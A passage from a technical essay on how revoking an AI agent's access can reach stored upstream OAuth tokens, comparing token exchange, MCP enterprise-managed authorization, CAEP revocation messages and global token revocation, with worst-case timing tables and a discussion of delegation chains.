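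Five involved the trick that Alice played on Bob in the earlier example, where an attacker starts a connection and the victim finishes it. These are awkward to fix because the agent's application knows who is logged in, but the token manager receives the authorization code. The token manager therefore has to send the browser back to the application to confirm that the same person started and finished the login.

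That extra redirect caused the remaining two flaws, both at Microsoft. An attacker could choose where the browser went next and so collect the code. Microsoft rated one flaw critical. For agents inside chat applications, where a browser can't easily return to the conversation, Copilot Studio asks the user to copy a PIN into the chat. Luo and colleagues reported that Microsoft had fixed all its flaws by the time of the talk, but several other vendors had not.

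An internal gateway like the one at Kumar's company is less exposed to malicious applications, because the company decides which tool servers to register. But the unfinished-login trick needs only a second user, so a dishonest colleague could try it on any gateway that doesn't check whether the same person started and finished the login.

The central switch also fails to cut off a mis-linked token. In the Dropbox example, the platform stored the victim's token under the attacker's account. If the victim's company disables the victim's agent or deletes the victim's connection, the platform changes only the records under the victim's name, and the attacker's connection keeps working. As with the attacker's client at an MCP proxy, the victim would have to revoke the whole platform's grant at Dropbox, and would first need a reason to distrust a platform that appears to be working normally.

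## Proposals for making revocation reach the upstream service

With the controls described so far, somebody has to remember to cancel the upstream token separately. Three designs try to end the token's access when the agent's access ends. Token exchange replaces the stored token with one that lasts about a minute. Enterprise-managed authorization requires the company's login system to approve each connection. Revocation messages notify other servers, including other companies' servers, that access has ended.

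### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines the standard request for exchanging the agent's live token for one for the upstream service.

Suppose the sales manager's company runs the customer database itself, and the database accepts tokens from the company's authorization server:

1. At 10:03 the agent calls "search contracts" with its agent-facing token.
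2. The tool server sends that token to the authorization server in a field named `subject_token`, which represents the user. It also sends the database's address and its own client credentials. It can add an `actor_token`, which represents whoever is acting for the user.
3. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its policy for the database and returns a new access token.
4. The tool server presents the new token to the database and gets the contracts.

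The database never receives the agent's token, so this isn't token passthrough. The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Issuer (`iss`) | The company's authorization server |
| User (`sub`) | The sales manager |
| Actor (`act`) | The tool server, with the sales agent nested inside as an earlier actor |
| Audience (`aud`) | The customer database |
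| Scope (`scope`) | `read` |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:04 |

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the token names both the user and whoever is acting for the user. The authorization server can instead issue a token that names only the manager, which they call impersonation. The database then can't distinguish the tool server from the manager. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, also defined a `may_act` field for naming an authorized actor.

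Revoking the agent-facing token doesn't automatically cancel an upstream token that the server has already obtained. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens, and they leave it to each implementation whether to pass on revocations. The design therefore depends on short token lifetimes, such as one minute for the new token in their example.

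It also depends on the authorization server not issuing a refresh token. Jones and colleagues expect that servers typically won't issue one, but they allow it when a client needs access after the original credential has expired. A tool server that gets a refresh token must again store a long-lived credential.

The authorization server must also check more than the agent-facing token's signature and expiry time. If it checks only those, exchanges continue until the token expires at 10:15. If it also looks up the agent's status at each exchange, it will refuse the first exchange after the administrator disables the agent at 10:05. The standard leaves these checks to the rules for each type of token.

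Token exchange is an approved internet standard, and the gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe can use it for some upstream services. The upstream service must trust the authorization server, and it must also read the `act` field if it is to treat agents differently. Within one company, setting up both is mostly configuration. The drawbacks are more traffic to the authorization server and tool calls that fail whenever that server is down.

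### Enterprise-managed authorization

A database vendor usually has its own authorization server and no reason to accept a customer's access tokens. But the vendor may already trust the customer's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to many applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends that trust to cover API access as well as sign-in. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization extension uses this design.

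Suppose now that an outside supplier runs the contracts tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes a flow that would work like this:

1. The manager signs in to the agent's software through the company's identity provider. The software receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who logged in.
2. The software sends the assertion back to the identity provider and requests access to the tool server. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy, for example whether the manager's group may use this server.
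3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns an identity assertion grant. This is a short-lived signed document that names the manager, the software's client ID and the one authorization server that should accept it.
4. The software presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server, which validates it and issues an agent-facing token.
5. The software calls the tool server with that token.

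The manager never sees a consent page for the tool server. Anthropic's developer guide explains that the identity provider puts a fixed client ID in each grant, so the software can't use one that it registered on the spot. An attacker therefore can't use this route for the kind of attack that worked against Square's server, though the tool server may still offer the ordinary login.

All five steps concern the connection between the agent's software and the tool server. The extension doesn't govern how the tool server gets its upstream token, so if the supplier's server stores a refresh token for the customer database, the extension doesn't affect that token.

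The gap is smaller when one vendor runs both the tool server and the service behind it. Atlassian, for example, checks the grant and then issues its own scoped tokens for its MCP server. The customer's policy then applies at the vendor that holds the data. The vendor's MCP server may still store another token internally, though, as Mittwald's did.

#### Where the refresh token goes

Parecki and colleagues say the authorization server that accepts the grant "SHOULD NOT" issue a refresh token, which allows exceptions. Without a refresh token, the software goes back to the identity provider for a new grant when the access token expires, and the identity provider can refuse.

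The software needs a credential for that request too. According to Anthropic, Claude gets a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider when a user signs in, and uses it to request new assertions without involving the user. This credential is still long-lived, but the company's own identity provider issues it and must check that it is still valid before approving another grant. An administrator can cancel it without asking a vendor for help.

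#### Repeating the process upstream

The tool server could use the same grant design for its own connection to the customer database. Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing a grant at a different authorization server, so the tool server would have to act as a client and request a new one. They allow this for each further connection, provided that the next service trusts the identity provider that issues the grant.

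The tool server can't reuse the agent software's assertion, because the identity provider must check that an assertion's audience matches the client presenting it. The manager would therefore need to sign in to the tool server as well. The tool server might then store a refresh token from the identity provider. Thieves could still target that token, but the company could cancel it more easily than one from the database vendor.

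A second grant also wouldn't necessarily be tied to the agent, since it names the manager and the tool server. The software may send an actor token with its request, but the draft doesn't define how the identity provider should handle it. If the administrator disabled only the agent, the identity provider could keep approving the tool server's requests on the manager's behalf.

#### How immediate the revocation is

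Revocation at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients", as the Model Context Protocol's page on the extension puts it, only for new grants. The identity provider didn't issue the access tokens and can't cancel them itself. The example access token in the draft lasts 24 hours (86,400 seconds). Anthropic leaves the lifetime to the server's operator and gives one hour as an example of a short lifetime.

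#### Current standing

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) declared the extension stable in June 2026. At launch, the project listed Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients. Servers from seven vendors supported it, including Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. In its guide, Anthropic still described its implementation as a beta with a waiting list, and Atlassian called its own a private beta.

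The underlying grant is less settled. Its May 2026 version was a working draft of the IETF's OAuth group, due to expire on 22 November 2026. Such drafts last at most six months unless a new version replaces them, so products may have to adapt to further changes.

### Revocation messages

Both of these designs rely on tokens expiring. A company can also announce a revocation when it happens, using two standards that the OpenID Foundation published in August 2025. The Shared Signals Framework carries messages about security events between companies, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of the messages. OpenID Foundation (2025) allows these messages to be about "human or robotic principals", so an AI agent could be the subject of one.

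In the original example, where the company runs the tool server and a vendor runs the database, the messages would work like this:

1. In advance, the receiver sets up a stream of events with the company's identity provider. The receiver might be the tool server or the vendor's authorization server.
2. When the administrator disables the agent at 10:05, the identity provider creates a signed "session revoked" message that identifies whose session ended and can include the time and reason.
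3. The identity provider pushes the message to the receiver, or holds it until the receiver next polls for new events.
4. The receiver verifies the signature, looks for matching sessions and takes whatever action its developers have programmed.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a message that signals that a session has been revoked. Its effect on a stored upstream token depends on the receiver. The message can also arrive some time after the revocation. In one illustrative example, the sender created it 168 seconds after the event.

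#### Who has to receive the message

The tool server is the most useful receiver for a message about one agent, because it can tell its agents apart. It could reject the agent's calls, stop its scheduled jobs and ask the vendor to revoke the upstream token if no other agent needs it. This requires a working, honest tool server. A message to Context.ai after it had closed its servers would have had no effect, and a thief with a copied token can ignore messages.

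The vendor's authorization server can cancel the token regardless of what the tool server does. But its records list only the manager and the tool server, so a message that identifies only the agent would match nothing. If the message names the manager instead, the vendor may end the manager's own sessions and disconnect every other agent.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements so that different products can exchange these messages. The July draft requires support for subjects identified by email address, or by an issuer and an identifier at that issuer. The second format could name an agent if both companies agreed on its identifier. A product can comply without supporting session revocation, because it has to implement only one of three uses and the other two concern changes to credentials and devices. A buyer would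 need to ask which uses a product supports.

Their profile lets a receiver request a test message to check that its stream works. If the receiver tested often enough, this would catch a broken connection like the one Liu and colleagues created in their experiment. The test wouldn't show whether the receiver had cancelled a token.

The OpenID Foundation has approved both standards in final form, as Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports. An older standard for ending sessions at other applications has been final since 2022, but "almost nobody implements" it, according to WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has*. That is one vendor's impression, not a count, but it is a reason not to assume that the newer standards will be widely adopted.

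#### A direct instruction to revoke

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a more direct method. The company's identity provider sends a request to a special address at the vendor's authorization server, identifying a user by email or another identifier. The vendor must then revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new tokens. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens where technically possible.

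This doesn't depend on the tool server, so it would work even if a thief controlled the server. But the request has no field for an agent or a client application. To cut off one agent at 10:05, the administrator would have to revoke every token the sales manager has at the vendor, including those for the manager's phone and for agents that are working properly. This method suits a departing employee or a stolen account much better than a faulty agent.

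A success response means only that the vendor has accepted the request and begun revoking. The vendor can later confirm completion with a "session revoked" message, but doesn't have to. Parecki also warns that attackers could use the address to log people out, and recommends narrowly scoped credentials for calling it.

The draft was Parecki's individual submission, which the IETF had not endorsed, and it expired in August 2026. Vendors could still implement it, but customers are unlikely to find one that does.

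### The longest remaining access after 10:05

The worst case for each design depends on several lifetimes. The following calculation uses these assumptions:

- The agent-facing token expires at 10:15, except under enterprise-managed authorization, where the identity assertion grant lasts 5 minutes and the access token 24 hours, as in the draft's examples.
- Token exchange produces upstream tokens that last one minute, without refresh tokens.
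- In the designs with revocation messages, the upstream access token lasts 60 minutes, and the tool server may renew it until the moment of revocation.
- A tool server that receives messages polls every five minutes and needs one more minute to act. A vendor takes five minutes to carry out a global revocation.
- Clocks agree, nobody revokes anything by hand, and no message gets lost.

| Design | Latest time the agent can get contracts | Latest time an upstream token works |
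| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored refresh token, as in the original example | 10:15 | No limit |
| Token exchange, with a check of the agent's status each time | 10:06 | 10:06 |
| Token exchange, with a check of signature and expiry only | 10:15 | 10:16 |
| Enterprise-managed authorization for the agent's connection only | 10:10 the next day | No limit |
| The same grant process for both connections, with the identity provider refusing both from 10:05 | 10:10 the next day | 10:10 the next day |
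| "Session revoked" message to the tool server, which rejects the agent and revokes the upstream token | 10:11 | 10:11, or 11:11 if the vendor cancels only refresh tokens |
| Global token revocation at the vendor | 10:10, or 10:15 if the vendor cancels only refresh tokens | 10:10, or 11:10 if the vendor cancels only refresh tokens |

The figures run into the next day because the software could receive a grant just before 10:05 and redeem it just before 10:10 for a 24-hour token. With one-hour access tokens, access would end by 11:10 the same morning. An operator that adopts enterprise-managed authorization but copies the draft's example lifetime could give a disabled agent much more time than the original fifteen-minute token did. The operator can avoid this by issuing shorter-lived tokens or checking each call.

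The figures for revocation messages are the least reliable because they depend on other parties. If the message never arrives, or the receiver ignores it, the upstream token again has no limit. Token exchange has the best worst case because the tool server's access expires unless someone renews it, so no message has to get through.

With token exchange, an attacker who breaks into the tool server and copies the stored tokens has about a minute to use them. But if the attacker keeps access to the server, they can take each new token as other agents make calls, and disabling one agent wouldn't stop this.

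### Objections and replies

#### Unattended jobs

Under strict token exchange, the job that checks for expiring contracts at 2 a.m. fails because it has no live agent token to exchange. That is the desired result if the job's agent has been disabled, but it also stops jobs the company wants to keep.

One answer is to give such a job its own identity. Model Context Protocol has another optional extension, OAuth Client Credentials, for programs that connect without a user. An administrator could then disable the job's registration without affecting the manager. But like enterprise-managed authorization, this extension governs only the connection to the tool server, so the upstream connection would still have to be handled separately.

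For work in a user's name, a better approach is for the job to store a long-lived refresh token from the company's identity provider and use it to request a new grant each night. The job could run for years without holding lasting access, because the identity provider could refuse any night's request. This works only if the database vendor supports the grant.

#### Upstream services that support none of this

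Seven vendors' servers account for a small share of the services a company's agents might use, and the identity provider and the agent's software also have to support the method. Anthropic notes that, so far, only some commercial authorization servers can accept an identity assertion.

Parecki and colleagues suggest that software try the identity assertion grant first and fall back to an ordinary OAuth login if the service doesn't support it. This is practical, but the ordinary login may again produce a long-lived refresh token. An administrator who sees "enterprise-managed authorization" in a product's settings could easily assume it covers every connection. The company would need a list of the connections that used the fallback and a separate procedure for revoking them.

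Because support is lacking, a company could start with the services that hold its most sensitive data, where it may have enough influence over vendors to ask them to add it. For other services, the tool server can still send the vendor a standard revocation request when an agent loses access. This requires some programming but no new standard.

#### Trust between companies

Under the identity assertion grant, the database vendor gives data to a tool server because a customer's identity provider approved the access. An attacker who took over that identity provider could issue grants in the name of any employee. A large provider such as Okta would be an attractive target because so many services would rely on it.

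Much of this risk already exists, because the grant is only for services that trust the identity provider for sign-in, and an attacker who controls sign-in can usually log in as an employee anyway. The vendor can also narrow or refuse the access in a grant, and the client must normally prove its own identity, so a forged grant alone isn't enough to get access. Anthropic tells server operators to keep a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer, so that one customer's provider can't approve access to another's data.

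Setup is still a burden because the company, the tool server's operator and the vendor each need to register or configure the others, and small companies may not have an identity provider. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that businesses should manage access to outside applications centrally rather than ask each user for consent. The consent page remains the sensible choice for an individual with a personal account, which has no administrator.

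#### Shared credentials

None of the three designs fully solves the problem of several agents sharing one upstream credential. Token exchange avoids it only if each agent's calls produce separate tokens, and global token revocation makes it worse because it revokes all of the user's tokens.

The tool server can refuse requests from a disabled agent, but it can't stop a thief who uses a stolen credential to call the vendor directly. The vendor could tell good requests from bad only if each request carried a trustworthy record of the agent behind it.

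### Recording the chain of delegation

The `act` field in token exchange can hold such a record, but a chain may cross several companies, as when the manager's agent calls a second agent, which calls a tool server, which calls the database. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the existing standard lets the field include earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. An authorization server might therefore drop the sales agent's name after an earlier server had kept it.

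The June 2026 draft defines six profiles for handling the chain. The names of three of them, "full disclosure", "subset disclosure" and "actor-only disclosure", reflect the possibility that a company won't want its database vendor to learn the names of all its internal agents. But the vendor can't block an agent that the company has hidden from it, so more privacy means less precise revocation.

The April draft of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent the actor, and to indicate what kind of entity it is, in assertion grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. This could help fill a gap in the identity assertion grant, which McGuinness also helped write and which leaves how actors are processed to later extensions.

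These two proposals are specifications, not tested systems. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and publishing one doesn't show that anyone has built or tested the design. The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhu and Wang used running code, but they tested how revocations are delivered and enforced within small set-ups, not a delegation record that passes between real companies.

A record is also reliable only if the authorization server makes the right checks. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a valid token for a user with an unrelated token for an actor, and get a grant that overstates what the actor may do. The server therefore has to confirm both that the tokens are genuine and that this agent may act for this manager.

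Even with a correct chain, the database vendor must find out that the company has disabled the agent. The vendor could receive a revocation message that names the agent in the same way as the chain does, or the company could issue only short-lived tokens and stop renewing them. Neither is possible if the upstream service accepts only a static API key, because the key has no expiry and no field for a user or an agent.
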